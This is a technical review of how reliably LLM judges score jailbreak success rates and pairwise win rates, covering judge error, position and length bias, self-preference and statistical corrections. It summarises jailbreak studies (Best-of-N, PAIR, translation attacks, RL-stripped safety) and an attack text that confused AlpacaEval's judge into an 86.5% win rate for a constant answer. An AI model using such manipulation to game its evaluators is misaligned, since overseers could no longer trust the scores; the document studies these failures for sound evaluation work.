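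The accuracy measured for any single pairing of attack and model is noisy. The 2,746 balanced responses are spread over 20 pairings, about 137 each, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 8 points either side. An accuracy of 45% is therefore compatible with guessing, and the 13-point gap between the two models is only just larger than chance would readily produce, even before allowing for its selection as a highlighted example from a large grid. The general claim that accuracy varies is more believable than any particular pair of numbers.

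Differences in the judge's precision between attacks changed the ranking of methods on Gemma 3 1B. Best-of-N had the highest reported ASR of the methods compared, but it came last after the researchers multiplied each method's ASR by the judge's precision for that method, presumably because its many attempts had accumulated false positives. This correction roughly removes false successes but does not add back successes the judge missed. It also suits a search that stops at its first flag better than one that continues and may succeed later, so the reversal is best read as a warning that judge error can differ by attack rather than as a corrected ranking.

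The researchers also tracked three measures as each attack was optimised. Human-rated harmfulness stayed roughly flat, and the judges' scores and accuracy showed no steady rise. The preprint suggests that optimisation may be exploiting quirks of the judge. But people saw only flagged responses throughout, so an attack that produced ten times as many harmful responses and ten times as many flags would give the same flat line. The appendix offers a simpler explanation, that attacks mainly stop the model from refusing and do not make its answers more harmful after that.

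To compare topics, the researchers ranked the 100 requests by how accurately the judges labeled the responses to them. The easiest 41 form a proposed benchmark, ReliableBench, on which average accuracy is 70%. Part of the gain over the full set must be luck, because the researchers used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. If all 100 requests were equally hard, with about 27 balanced responses each, picking the 41 with the highest measured accuracy would still appear to raise accuracy by 4 to 9 points, depending on how much the judges' errors overlap. The researchers also balanced the responses by model and attack but not by request, so a request whose flagged responses were nearly all harmful would look easy for any judge that labels almost everything harmful. New labels on the same 41 requests would show how much of the gain is real.

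A benchmark restricted to requests that judges handle well no longer covers the other 59. The researchers suggest that propaganda may be harder for judges to assess than explicit violence. If so, an ASR measured only on the easily judged requests would be weak evidence of how often attacks elicit propaganda.

Superficial changes to a response can also mislead judges, as *Judge Reliability Harness* found in tests of four judges on four benchmarks.

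### Judges that are wrong together

Without human labels, a natural check is to run several judges and see whether they agree. The *Coin Flip* researchers measured agreement with a concordance score. If a share s of the judges call a response harmful, then

concordance = 1 + s × log₂ s + (1 − s) × log₂(1 − s).

With four judges, concordance is 1 when they are unanimous, 0.19 when they split three to one, and 0 when they split evenly. A request's average concordance across its responses did not reliably predict the judges' accuracy. On several requests, the judges were almost always unanimous but usually wrong.

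To test whether the same responses are hard for every judge, the researchers held out one judge at a time and selected the responses that the other three all got wrong. The held-out judges did badly on these responses. One judge's accuracy fell from 54% overall to 17%, and another's fell from 59% to 30%.

A common tendency to flag responses as harmful can produce a drop like this even without shared blind spots. Suppose four judges each flag 90% of harmful responses and 80% of harmless ones, with errors that are otherwise independent. Each has a balanced accuracy of 55%. When three of them are wrong about a response, it is almost certainly harmless, and the fourth will be right only 20% of the time. The filter adds to this effect because it keeps only responses that a judge had already flagged. With either cause, the judges' agreement carries little information.

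Shared errors also show up in data without that filter. Mazeika and colleagues released a second classifier, built on a different base model with half of the fine-tuning data, so that attack developers would not tune their methods on the one used for scoring. On about 600 human-labelled responses, the two classifiers made 51 and 41 errors and shared 26 of them. If the errors were independent, only three or four would have overlapped. Mazeika and colleagues took the results as a sign that the classifiers were distinct enough, but an attack that fools one is much more likely than average to fool the other.

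Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a different task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The human reference was the majority of 100 annotators per item. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation r,

effective number of votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r).

The errors of nine models from seven companies had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes their nine votes equivalent to 2.2 independent ones (the "effective votes"). All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one. Their unanimous answers were right 91% of the time. Adding more judges barely helps, because at this correlation the number of effective votes cannot exceed about 2.6. A test in which judges picked the better of two answers, the format used for win rates, gave 2.0 effective votes. Neither test used jailbreak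 responses, so the exact numbers may not carry over, but models that make the same mistakes on sentence logic could easily share mistakes on harmfulness.

Consistent verdicts from a single judge are no safer to trust. The annotator in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* also read 80 responses on which the main judge had given the same verdict in all five runs, and disagreed with 17 of those verdicts. On responses where the five runs had split, the annotator's agreement with the judge's final label was no better than chance. Repeated runs can still help a team find the responses that most need human review.

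### Willingness to comply or usable harm

A judge's measured bias also depends on what the human labellers were looking for. Mazeika and colleagues count a response as a success if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked. Buggy code for a keylogger (a program that secretly records keystrokes) counts, but a response with no code does not. They chose this rule to separate a model's safeguards from its abilities. The *Coin Flip* labellers also rated compliance, and instructions that would fail in practice could still get the top level. Souly and colleagues instead wanted to know how much a response would help an attacker.

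Suppose that 200 of 1,000 responses attempt to comply and 80 of those are usable. If a judge flags exactly the 200 attempts, its estimate is unbiased for the compliance rate but 12 percentage points too high for the rate of usable harm. A developer testing safety training cares about compliance, because a more capable successor with the same weakness might turn failed attempts into working ones. For someone estimating what an attacker could do with the model today, the 120 unusable answers are false positives.

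Souly and colleagues call jailbreaks that produce such answers "empty". An earlier paper reported a 43% ASR on GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and included a truncated response that seemed to begin bomb-making instructions. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce the attack, the full responses were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

They used the median of five labellers' scores, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, as the human score, so a judge's bias is its average score minus the average human score. They also ranked the attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo by each judge's scores and by the human scores, and computed the correlation between the two rankings (1 for identical orders, −1 for reversed ones).

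| Judge | Bias | Rank correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| String matching | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| GPT-4 with a harmfulness scale | +0.21 | 0.16 |
| PAIR's judge prompt | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |
| OpenAI moderation | −0.16 | −0.10 |

The attacks that string matching ranked highest tended to be ones that people ranked low, so its error was worse than a constant added to every attack's score. The HarmBench classifier did nearly as well as the StrongREJECT rubric, although its developers built it to detect any attempt at a harmful task, including useless ones. Either few of the attempts in this set were useless, or the classifier's misses offset its false positives.

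Souly and colleagues suggest that string matching and similar judges overestimate success because the jailbreaks that overcome refusals also make models less capable. To test this, they applied 37 jailbreaks to Dolphin, a model without safety training that answers harmful requests anyway, so any loss of quality should come from the jailbreak alone. They also tested the jailbreaks on GPT-4o with 171 harmless multiple-choice questions. In both tests, the jailbreaks that produced the most non-refusals in safety-trained models tended to lower performance. This result is somewhat favoured by their use of string matching to measure non-refusal. String matching counts gibberish as a non-refusal, so a jailbreak that scrambles a model's output would seem both to overcome refusals and to damage ability. Some attacks avoid this trade-off. PAIR and a persuasion method drew detailed harmful answers from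 all three safety-trained models in the study.

*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) tries to detect empty answers more directly, with a method that checks whether the response answers the question. It tests the method on responses from StrongREJECT, about 21% of which are successes according to the human labels. The method's F1 score, which combines precision and sensitivity and is 1 for a perfect judge, was between 0.61 and 0.69 depending on the language model used. Plain prompted judges scored between 0.07 and 0.58.

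The difference looks much smaller in average error, which is about 0.15 for the new method and 0.19 for the plain judges. But a judge that scored every response zero would have an average error of roughly 0.2 on these labels, based on figures from Souly and colleagues. Average error can therefore make a judge that finds almost no successes look fairly accurate, much as agreement can when an attribute is rare.

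The same comparison shows that a prompt's published accuracy guarantees little. Souly and colleagues ran the StrongREJECT rubric on GPT-4o-mini and got an average error of 0.077. In *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, its error on the Qwen and Ministral models was 0.38 to 0.39, about five times as large and worse than always answering zero.

Empty answers are unlikely to disappear as models improve, because some ways of removing safety training encourage them. *Behind Harmful Compliance* (2026) found that models jailbroken with reinforcement learning that rewards compliance give answers that appear to fulfil requests, whether or not the models can fulfil them. After 50 additional training steps that rewarded admitting inability, empty answers became much less common, while harmful compliance largely remained. An ASR based on willingness would barely change, even though many of the answers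 it counted before the additional training were fabricated.

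## Experiments comparing human and LLM win rates

A judge reads one response at a time to measure an attack success rate, but it compares two answers to the same question to measure a win rate, so the order of the answers, their relative length and which models wrote them can affect the verdict. Some researchers change one of these features and check whether the verdict changes. Others compare verdicts with human votes on the same answers. People also have preferences about length and style, so except for order, only the comparison with human votes can show that a win rate is wrong.

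### From paired answers to a leaderboard

The AlpacaEval 2.0 leaderboard gives every model the same 805 questions and compares its answers with those of one reference model. The same 2023 version of GPT-4 is both the reference model and the judge (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025, *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*). Other leaderboards compare many models with one another, as Chatbot Arena does with human voters.

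For each pair of answers from models A and B, the judge picks one or declares a tie, and A scores 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and one half for a tie. A's average score is its win rate against B. To put all the models on one scale, the evaluator then fits a Bradley-Terry model, which finds the strengths that make the observed results most likely. Chatbot Arena's code for this step is public. Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024), in *Polyrating*, follow Chatbot Arena in counting a tie as half a win. They also tried statistical models that treat ties as a separate outcome, but found no significant practical advantage.

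The treatment of ties can still change a win rate. Han and Kim kept only contests in which the voter picked a side, but 12% to 22% of their judges' final verdicts were ties. If a judge declares a tie on a random 20% of contests and matches the voters on the rest, a true win rate of 70% becomes 66% when each tie counts as half a win.

The fit cannot tell a better answer from one that the judge favours for some other reason. A simple way to see this is to write the log-odds of a verdict (the logarithm of the odds) as a sum:

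log-odds that the judge picks A = (strength of A − strength of B) + position effect + length and style effect + authorship effect.

An ordinary Bradley-Terry fit includes only the difference in strengths, so other effects bias the estimated strengths whenever they benefit some models more than others. For example, if the judge is biased toward long answers, a wordy model gets a higher rating. Position bias is easier to deal with because the evaluator chooses the order of the answers.

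### Position

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to generate two answers to each opening question in MT-Bench, then had three LLM judges compare them in both orders. This is a hard test, since even people could not always tell which answer was better. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time, favoured the first answer 30% of the time and favoured the second 5% of the time. GPT-3.5 was consistent 46% of the time and Claude v1 24%. Claude's bias was partly due to the label "Assistant A". When the researchers renamed the assistants, Claude favoured the first answer in 11% of cases, down from 75%. They suspected that position bias comes from the training data or from the way these models process text from left to right.

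By 2026, the best judges had almost no net preference for either position. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50% for 21 judges on MT-Bench. The gap ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. Frontier and reasoning models generally had smaller gaps than small models, but GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 had gaps of at least 5 points. GPT-4's results from 2023 correspond to a gap of about 12 points, on pairs that were harder to tell apart.

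A judge can have little net preference for either position and still be unstable. If it picks the first answer in both orders on 15% of pairs and the second answer in both orders on another 15%, its net preference is zero, but its choice of model flips on 30% of pairs. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) measures this flip rate for four judges, each of which compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders. When the judges had to pick a winner, the rate ranged from 24% for GPT-OSS-120b to 53% for DeepSeek-V3.1. The paper separately counts pairs on which a judge answers "equal" in one order and picks a winner in the other, because ignoring those cases makes a judge look more stable than it is.

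The favoured position also varies. *BayesJudge* (2026) looked at 908 comparisons of summaries in which the order affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict. Haiku chose the second position both times in 794 of them and the first position both times in only one. On Han and Kim's chat contests, the same model gave consistent results 83% of the time, so position bias measured on one task is a poor guide to position bias on another.

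Dekoninck and colleagues found that position was worth about 38 rating points with an LLM judge and 3 with human voters. On the Elo scale, 38 points corresponds to a win rate of about 55% against an equally strong model. (The paper's formula uses a natural exponential instead of a power of ten, which would give 52%.) At the time, only 50 points separated the first and tenth models on Chatbot Arena.

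How much this affects the final win rate depends on how the evaluator handles answer order. Suppose people prefer model A's answers 60% of the time, and a judge picks the first answer regardless of content on 20% of comparisons and agrees with people on the rest. The table shows A's reported win rate if those 20% are a random sample of comparisons, and if they are all comparisons on which people are evenly split.

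| Handling of order | Random sample | Evenly split comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| A always first | 68% | 70% |
| A always second | 48% | 50% |
| Both orders, conflicts count as half a win | 58% | 60% |
| Both orders, conflicts dropped | 60% | 62.5% |

Judging each pair in both orders removes the advantage of a position, but the right way to count conflicting verdicts depends on where they occur. Counting a conflict as half a win is correct if conflicts occur where people are evenly split, while dropping them is correct if they occur at random. *Pair Difficulty Matters* gives some support for half a win, because it finds that the comparisons that cause most of the inconsistency often matter least for recovering the human ranking. Randomising the order needs half as many judgements as running both orders and gives the same result on average as counting half a win, but with more noise.

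Swapping the order of the answers does not remove biases toward properties of the answers themselves, such as length. A judge that prefers longer answers will consistently choose them in either position. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most consistent of Han and Kim's five judges, at 89%, but its ranking was further from the voters' than those of Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which were consistent 83% and 86% of the time. *DIAL* (2026) treats order effects and these other biases as separate problems. It estimates the order effect as an extra term in a Bradley-Terry model and uses a limited number of human comparisons to align the result with people's preferences.

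### Length and style

Length is harder to handle because a longer answer often contains more useful information. To isolate the effect of length, Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword the list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original. Claude v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the padded answer in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did in two. All three judges reliably declared a tie between identical answers, so the padding misled them. With so few items, GPT-4's underlying failure rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 28%.

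*Justice or Prejudice?* (Ye, Wang et al., 2025) automates this kind of test. A language model lengthens one of two answers without adding information, and the researchers check whether the judge's choice changes. They also rerun the original comparison, because a judge's verdict can change between identical runs. The rate of changed verdicts after lengthening minus the rate on reruns is a better measure of the length effect than the first rate alone.

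*GPT-4o Reversed Judgments in 39.4% of List Rewrites* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes a preprint by researchers at Microsoft and Yonsei University. GPT-4o reversed its choice in 39.4% of cases when the researchers rewrote answers as comprehensive lists, and in 36.6% when they changed the length. These figures are upper limits on the change in a win rate, since reversals in opposite directions cancel out. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the results may not apply to newer judges.

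The evidence on newer judges is less direct. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, had Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate the verbosity of other models' answers. Their ratings correlated with word count at 0.87, compared with 0.44 for human ratings, which Contreras takes as an instance of verbosity bias. But much of this difference could come from noise in the human ratings, which covered far fewer answers and had an estimated reliability of only 0.31. That reliability caps their correlation with any other measure at about 0.56, and correcting for it would raise 0.44 to about 0.79. Rating longer answers as more verbose also doesn't show that a judge prefers them.

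Human voters seem to favour longer answers. Dekoninck and colleagues fitted the same model to human votes from Chatbot Arena and to LLM verdicts from the WildBench benchmark. The table shows each feature's average effect in rating points.

| Feature | Human voters | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| Length | +41 | +48 |
| Readability | +11 | −4 |
| Positive sentiment | +8 | 0 |
| Repetitiveness | −5 | +9 |
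| Formality | −15 | −4 |

These are associations in existing data, and the different questions and models in the two datasets may explain part of the difference between the columns. Still, the association with length is similar in both columns, while the associations with readability and repetitiveness change sign from one column to the other. A judge can therefore agree with people fairly well about length and still misjudge a model whose answers are repetitive.

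### What length control estimates

Length-controlled AlpacaEval, which Yann Dubois and colleagues introduced in 2024, adjusts for length after the judge has given its verdicts. In outline, it fits a logistic regression for each model against the reference:

log-odds that the judge prefers the model = overall advantage + adjustment for the question's difficulty + c × length difference.

The regression estimates c by comparing questions with large length gaps to questions with small ones. The evaluator then sets the length difference to zero, keeps the other terms unchanged, converts each question's log-odds back to a probability, and averages the probabilities. The average predicts how often this judge would prefer the model if its answers were as long as the reference's and otherwise unchanged. Such answers may not exist, since shortening an answer usually removes some of its content.

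Arena's style control applies the same idea to human votes. It adds differences in length and formatting, such as headers, bold text and lists, to the Bradley-Terry model, then ranks models by their estimated strengths after accounting for these differences. The resulting ratings deliberately differ from voters' overall preferences, so they are more useful for comparing the content of models' answers than for predicting which answers people would choose.

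LLM judges are often used to estimate the human win rate, and removing the whole length effect can make that estimate worse. Suppose a judge prefers model A 64% of the time, and A's longer answers add 0.4 to the log-odds. Without that effect, the win rate would be 54%. If length adds 0.3 for people and they otherwise agree with the judge, the human win rate is 62%. The raw rate is about 2 points too high, while the length-controlled rate is about 7 points too low.

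More generally, write g for the judge's length effect, h for the human one and L for the length difference. If the judge and people agree about everything else, the errors in log-odds are

raw error = (g − h) × L

length-controlled error = −h × L.

When both effects are positive, length control moves the estimate closer to human preference only if g is more than twice h.

Dekoninck and colleagues' coefficients are close to this boundary. One unit of their length measure raises a rating by 252 points with the LLM judge and 131 with human voters, a ratio of 1.9. (The average effects of 48 and 41 points are closer together because length differences were smaller in the LLM-judged data.) For a typical length difference on Chatbot Arena, the raw rating would be about 38 points too high for the longer answer, and the controlled rating about 41 points too low. The two coefficients come from different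 datasets, so this doesn't show which error is larger, but length control isn't a safe default for estimating human preference.

Dekoninck and colleagues also note that length control has increased AlpacaEval's correlation with human judgments. This isn't a contradiction, because length may have affected the AlpacaEval judge more than twice as much as it affected people.

A better approach is to remove only the part of the length effect that people don't share, (g − h) × L. This requires human votes on some of the same comparisons. *Skewed Score* (Dubois, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, provides a suitable regression framework. It models each grade as a function of the grader, the model that wrote the answer and features such as length. An interaction term between grader and length, which lets the effect of length differ between graders, would measure g −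 h. An interaction between grader and model tests whether a grader favours particular models.

The framework is Bayesian, so it gives a range of plausible values for each effect, which helps when there are few human grades. The paper's examples use simulated data, so they show how to estimate these effects but not how large they are in real judges. Without human grades, the regression can measure how strongly a judge's verdicts depend on length, but not how much of that dependence human graders share.

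### A constant answer that wins 86.5% of the time

Zheng, Pang and colleagues tested how far manipulation can move a win rate from human preference. They submitted a "null model", which gives the same response to every question, to AlpacaEval 2.0. People would never prefer this response to a real answer, so its true win rate is zero. The null model's length-controlled win rate on the benchmark was 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified entry.

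Simple appeals for a high grade won less than 1% of comparisons. The successful text confused the judge about which parts of its prompt were the answers to compare. Varying the order of the answers, a usual safeguard, did not help because the researchers designed the text to work in either position. Length control, another usual safeguard, raised the text's win rate from 76.9% to 86.5% because the text was short.

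This was a deliberate attack on a judge from 2023, so it is little evidence about the size of ordinary bias. But AlpacaEval 2.0's high rank correlation with Chatbot Arena was measured on models that attempted to answer the questions, so it did not limit the error in the win rate of a model that made no attempt.

### A judge's own answers

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues found that Claude v1's win rate was about 25 points higher when it judged itself than when humans judged it, compared with the 10-point gap for GPT-4 mentioned earlier. But both judges also favoured some other models, and GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, so the researchers did not conclude that judges favour themselves. A controlled experiment was difficult because rewriting an answer in another model's style can change its quality.

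A judge may favour its own answers because it gives higher scores to text it finds predictable, as its own writing is likely to be. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites work linking self-preference to this kind of predictability, and studies finding that judges also favour models from the same family. But a strong model may also rate its own answers highly because they are good.

A judge's raw rate of preferring its own answers is not enough to distinguish between these explanations. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested judges on medical questions, and Claude Opus ranked its own answers above 99.4% of competing ones. But other judges also ranked Opus first, and its scores for its own answers were inflated by only 0.02 points on a 0-to-5 scale. Two GPT judges had the largest self-preference after adjustment, although their answers ranked second and fourth overall.

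In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own answers 0.86 points higher than other models' answers and Claude Opus 4.7 scored its own 0.51 points higher, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference in these raw gaps disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

Researchers have tried several ways of accounting for quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) uses a statistical model that separates self-bias from real differences in quality, without assuming that people and LLMs use the rating scale in the same way. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses tasks with verifiable answers to check whether the answer a judge preferred was better. Much of the self-preference in that study was justified, but judges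 still showed harmful self-preference when their own answers were wrong.

Those cases need a further comparison, because a judge that can't solve a question may favour wrong answers from any model. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) pairs each judge with a proxy, a model that gets the same questions right and wrong. It measures self-preference as how much more often the judge favours its own wrong answer than the proxy's.

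An LLM judge's error in estimating a human win rate is the judge's win rate minus the human win rate, whatever the cause. Arena measured this gap for twelve judges in September 2026 and summarised the result as judges preferring their own responses 70% more often than humans do (Arena, 2026). If this is a relative increase, as the wording suggests, a model whose responses people prefer 40% of the time would prefer its own responses 68% of the time.

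Han and Kim measured the same kind of gap by provider. The table shows, in percentage points, how much higher or lower each judge scored a provider's systems than the voters did. The last column is the gap for the judge's own provider minus the average gap for the four other providers, which include Mistral and Alibaba.

| Judge | Anthropic systems | Google systems | OpenAI systems | Own minus others |
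|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +10.1 | +8.1 | −1.9 | +17.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +7.2 | +9.1 | +0.2 | +12.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −10.4 | +12.6 | +9.9 | −13.6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +24.5 | −11.4 | −7.4 | −3.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −11.0 | +15.5 | +12.5 | +19.3 |

Provider identity may matter, but it cannot alone explain how these judges differ from voters. Flash-Lite has the largest apparent preference for its own provider, overrating Google's systems by 15.5 points. But Anthropic's Haiku overrates them by 12.6 points, and Flash-Lite overrates OpenAI's systems by almost as much as Google's. Opus and Sonnet overrate Anthropic's systems, though OpenAI's Luna overrates them far more.

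Even a moderate preference of this kind can change a ranking. Voters placed Claude Opus 4 seventh of nine systems, while Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 both placed it fourth.

### Agreement on rankings and on win rates

Haiku and Flash-Lite produced the best rankings in Han and Kim's study. Each ranking had a Kendall's τ of 0.89 with the voters' ranking, so only 2 of the 36 pairs of systems were in a different order. Yet the two models' scores for Anthropic, Google and OpenAI systems were wrong by about 10 to 16 points on average.

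Voters ranked the Google and OpenAI systems in the top four places and the Anthropic systems in the bottom three. Haiku and Flash-Lite overrated the top group and underrated the bottom one, so they exaggerated the differences that voters saw. This keeps the ranking mostly intact but makes the win rates too extreme, whereas symmetric judge errors compress them towards 50%.

A judge can exaggerate the difference between two models if its choices vary less than individual people's do. Suppose 80% of people prefer model A's answer on 70% of questions, and 80% prefer model B's on the other 30%. The human win rate for A is 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 20%, which is 62%. A judge that always picks the majority's choice gives A a win rate of 70%, which implies a lead of 147 Elo points instead of 85. Haiku and Flash-Lite may exaggerate differences in this way, but Han and Kim's data cannot confirm it because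 they include only one vote per contest.

When each contest has only one human vote, disagreement among people also limits how often any judge can match that vote. Han and Kim describe Arena's analysis of 1,460 contests, in which the voter agreed with the twelve judges only 60.6% of the time even when all twelve picked the same answer. The judges may share a bias, but a 60 to 40 split among people could also explain this result, because a judge that always picked the majority's choice would then match a single voter only 60% of the time.

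One solution is for the judge to cast fractional votes. Arena does this in AutoEval, a system that gives new models a provisional score before enough people have voted. A model trained on millions of human votes scores each answer, and AutoEval converts the difference between two answers' scores into a probability that people prefer one answer to the other. In the example above, a well-calibrated system would give A 0.8 of a vote on some questions and 0.2 on the others, and recover the correct 62%.

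Arena tested AutoEval on models released after April 2026, when its training data ended. Its rankings had a correlation above 0.98 with those from live votes. Most of its scores also fell within the confidence intervals of the live scores, which is more informative about win rates than the correlation. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when their true gap was over 10 points, and a 10-point gap corresponds to a win rate of only 51.4%. On individual votes, its text model was 8% to 10% more accurate than judges such as GPT-5. AutoEval was trained on voters' choices, but general-purpose judges were not, so its results are not evidence that their raw win rates are accurate.

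Without human votes, a team might check a result by repeating the comparison with a judge from another provider. Han and Kim tried this on the 23 pairs of systems with a statistically significant human preference. GPT-6 Luna reached a significant conclusion on 14 pairs and was right on 7. Requiring Haiku to agree as well left 8 conclusions, of which 7 were right. Haiku and Flash-Lite were each right on 22 pairs and wrong on the same one, so requiring them to agree changed nothing. A second judge can expose a bad one, but this method checks only which system is better, not the size of its lead.

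Human and LLM rankings can also disagree when models have nearly identical win rates. Huang et al. (2026), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, found that removing 0.003% of the human votes could change the top model on Chatbot Arena. Rankings based on LLM judges were not systematically more or less sensitive to such removals than those based on crowdsourced votes. When models are this close, a judge can estimate every win rate to within one percentage point and still rank a different model first.

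## Statistical methods for correcting a judge-based rate

A few hundred human labels can correct a rate computed from thousands of judge labels. The methods differ in how they use the human labels, but each assumes that some property is the same in the human-labelled outputs and the outputs under evaluation.

Suppose a judge flags 400 of 1,000 responses to an attack, so the reported ASR is 40%. The judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, so J is 0.6.

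### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

The misclassification formula gives the reported rate from the true one. Solving it for θ gives

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / J.

The epidemiologists Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for screening tests in 1978. In the example, it gives a true ASR of (0.40 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.10 / 0.6, or 16.7%. The judge would flag 30% of responses even if none were harmful, so the reported 40% is 10 points above that baseline. Each point of true ASR adds only 0.6 points to the reported rate, which is why the correction divides those 10 points by 0.6.

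With the same judge, the correction can be large or negligible, depending on the raw rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to estimates of how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make the same criticism. GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments matched, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%, so its crossover point is about 20%. For pairs of AI reviewers, the raw rate was also around 20%, and the correction changed it by less than one percentage point. For pairs that included a human, the raw rates were about 5% to 8%, and the formula gives corrected rates of roughly 2% to 6%.

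The corrected rate is negative whenever the reported rate is lower than the estimated false positive rate. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) applied the correction to a judge that checks whether recommended titles exist in a catalogue. On the film dataset MovieLens, specificity was estimated from three human labels, so the estimate could only be 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

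For more than two labels, such as win, tie and loss, Lee and colleagues replace sensitivity and specificity with a table of how often the judge gives each verdict for each human label, and invert the table as a matrix. Three labels require six error rates and a six-point scale requires 30, so many more rates must be estimated from the same human labels.

### How uncertain the corrected rate is

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. Write n for the number of judged responses, and m₁ and m₀ for the numbers of harmful and harmless responses in the calibration set, which people and the judge have both labelled. A standard approximation for small errors gives

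variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁] / J².

With 100 harmful and 100 harmless calibration responses, the three terms in the example are as follows.

| Source of uncertainty | Calculation | Term |
|---|---|---|
| Reported rate | 0.4 × 0.6 / 1,000 | 0.000240 |
| Specificity | 0.833² × 0.7 × 0.3 / 100 | 0.001458 |
| Sensitivity | 0.167² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 100 | 0.000025 |

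They add up to 0.001723. Dividing by J², or 0.36, gives a variance of 0.00479 and a standard error of 6.9 points. The 95% interval is ±1.96 standard errors, or ±13.6 points, so it runs from about 3% to 30%. Uncertainty in the specificity estimate accounts for 85% of the variance, because five in six responses are harmless and an error in the false positive rate affects all of them. Judging an unlimited number of further responses would only narrow the interval to ±12.6 points.

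The variance is divided by J² because the formula for θ divides by J, which multiplies any error in the numerator by 1/J and its variance by 1/J². If the judge had a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.5, J would be only 0.2, and the same calibration set would give ±44 points.

A correction this noisy can make the estimate less accurate. If the true ASR were 70%, close to this judge's crossover of 75%, the raw rate would be only 2 points too high on average, while the corrected rate would have a standard error of 4.8 points. Epidemiologists have long known about this problem, and Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis showing that the corrected estimate can have the larger mean squared error. But at a true ASR of 16.7%, the raw rate is 23 points too high, and the correction is clearly worth making.

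### The adjusted interval and the allocation of labels

The simple interval can be far too narrow with a small calibration set. If the judge makes no mistakes on 20 harmless responses, its estimated specificity is 1 and the specificity term is zero, as if those 20 labels had settled the matter. Lee and colleagues therefore use an interval that Zsolt Lang and Jenő Reiczigel developed for disease surveys. It adds one correct and one incorrect verdict to each half of the calibration set, and about two flagged and two unflagged responses to the judged sample (1.92 of each for a 95% interval). It then recalculates every quantity and moves the centre by

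shift = 2 × 1.96² × [θ × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/m₁ − (1 − θ) × specificity × (1 − specificity)/m₀].

Finally, it cuts off anything below 0 or above 1.

In the example, specificity becomes 71/102 and sensitivity 91/102, which puts the corrected ASR at 16.4%. The shift is −1.2 points and the half-width is 13.8 points, so the interval runs from 1.4% to 29.0%, compared with 3.1% to 30.2% for the simple interval. The adjustment matters little with 100 labels of each kind, but it matters more with fewer labels.

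Because specificity causes most of the uncertainty, an even split of the calibration labels is wasteful. Lee and colleagues derive an approximate rule for judges with high sensitivity and specificity:

m₀ / m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) × √[(1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity)].

They suggest starting with a pilot of about ten responses of each kind to estimate the two error rates, then dividing the rest of the budget according to the rule. In the example, the ratio is 1.5 × √3, or 2.6, so 144 of the 200 responses are harmless and 56 are harmful. This narrows the interval from ±13.6 to ±11.8 points. The rule is only a rough approximation here because the judge is far from perfect. Minimising the variance formula directly gives 177 harmless and 23 harmful responses, with an interval of ±11.2 points.

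Choosing the split assumes that the team can find harmful responses without much labelling. To find 100 in a random sample, people would have to label about 600 responses. Those labels would be enough to estimate the true ASR directly, to within ±3.0 points, without a judge. The correction makes more sense when the harmful examples already exist, for instance in a benchmark or an earlier study of the same judge.

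### Prediction-powered inference

If people can label a random sample of the responses under evaluation, those labels can estimate the ASR directly, without the judge. With 200 random labels and a true ASR of 16.7%, the variance is 0.167 × 0.833 / 200, or 0.000694, and the 95% interval is ±5.2 points. That is less than half the width of the Rogan-Gladen interval from the same number of labels. Even if the 200 random labels served as the calibration set, Rogan-Gladen would give about ±11.5 points, because it uses them only to measure the judge's errors and ignores how many of the 200 were harmful.

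Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs no estimate of sensitivity or specificity. By definition the true rate is the reported rate minus the bias, and a random labelled sample gives an unbiased estimate of the bias:

θ = (judge's rate on the unlabelled responses) − (judge's rate − human rate on the labelled ones).

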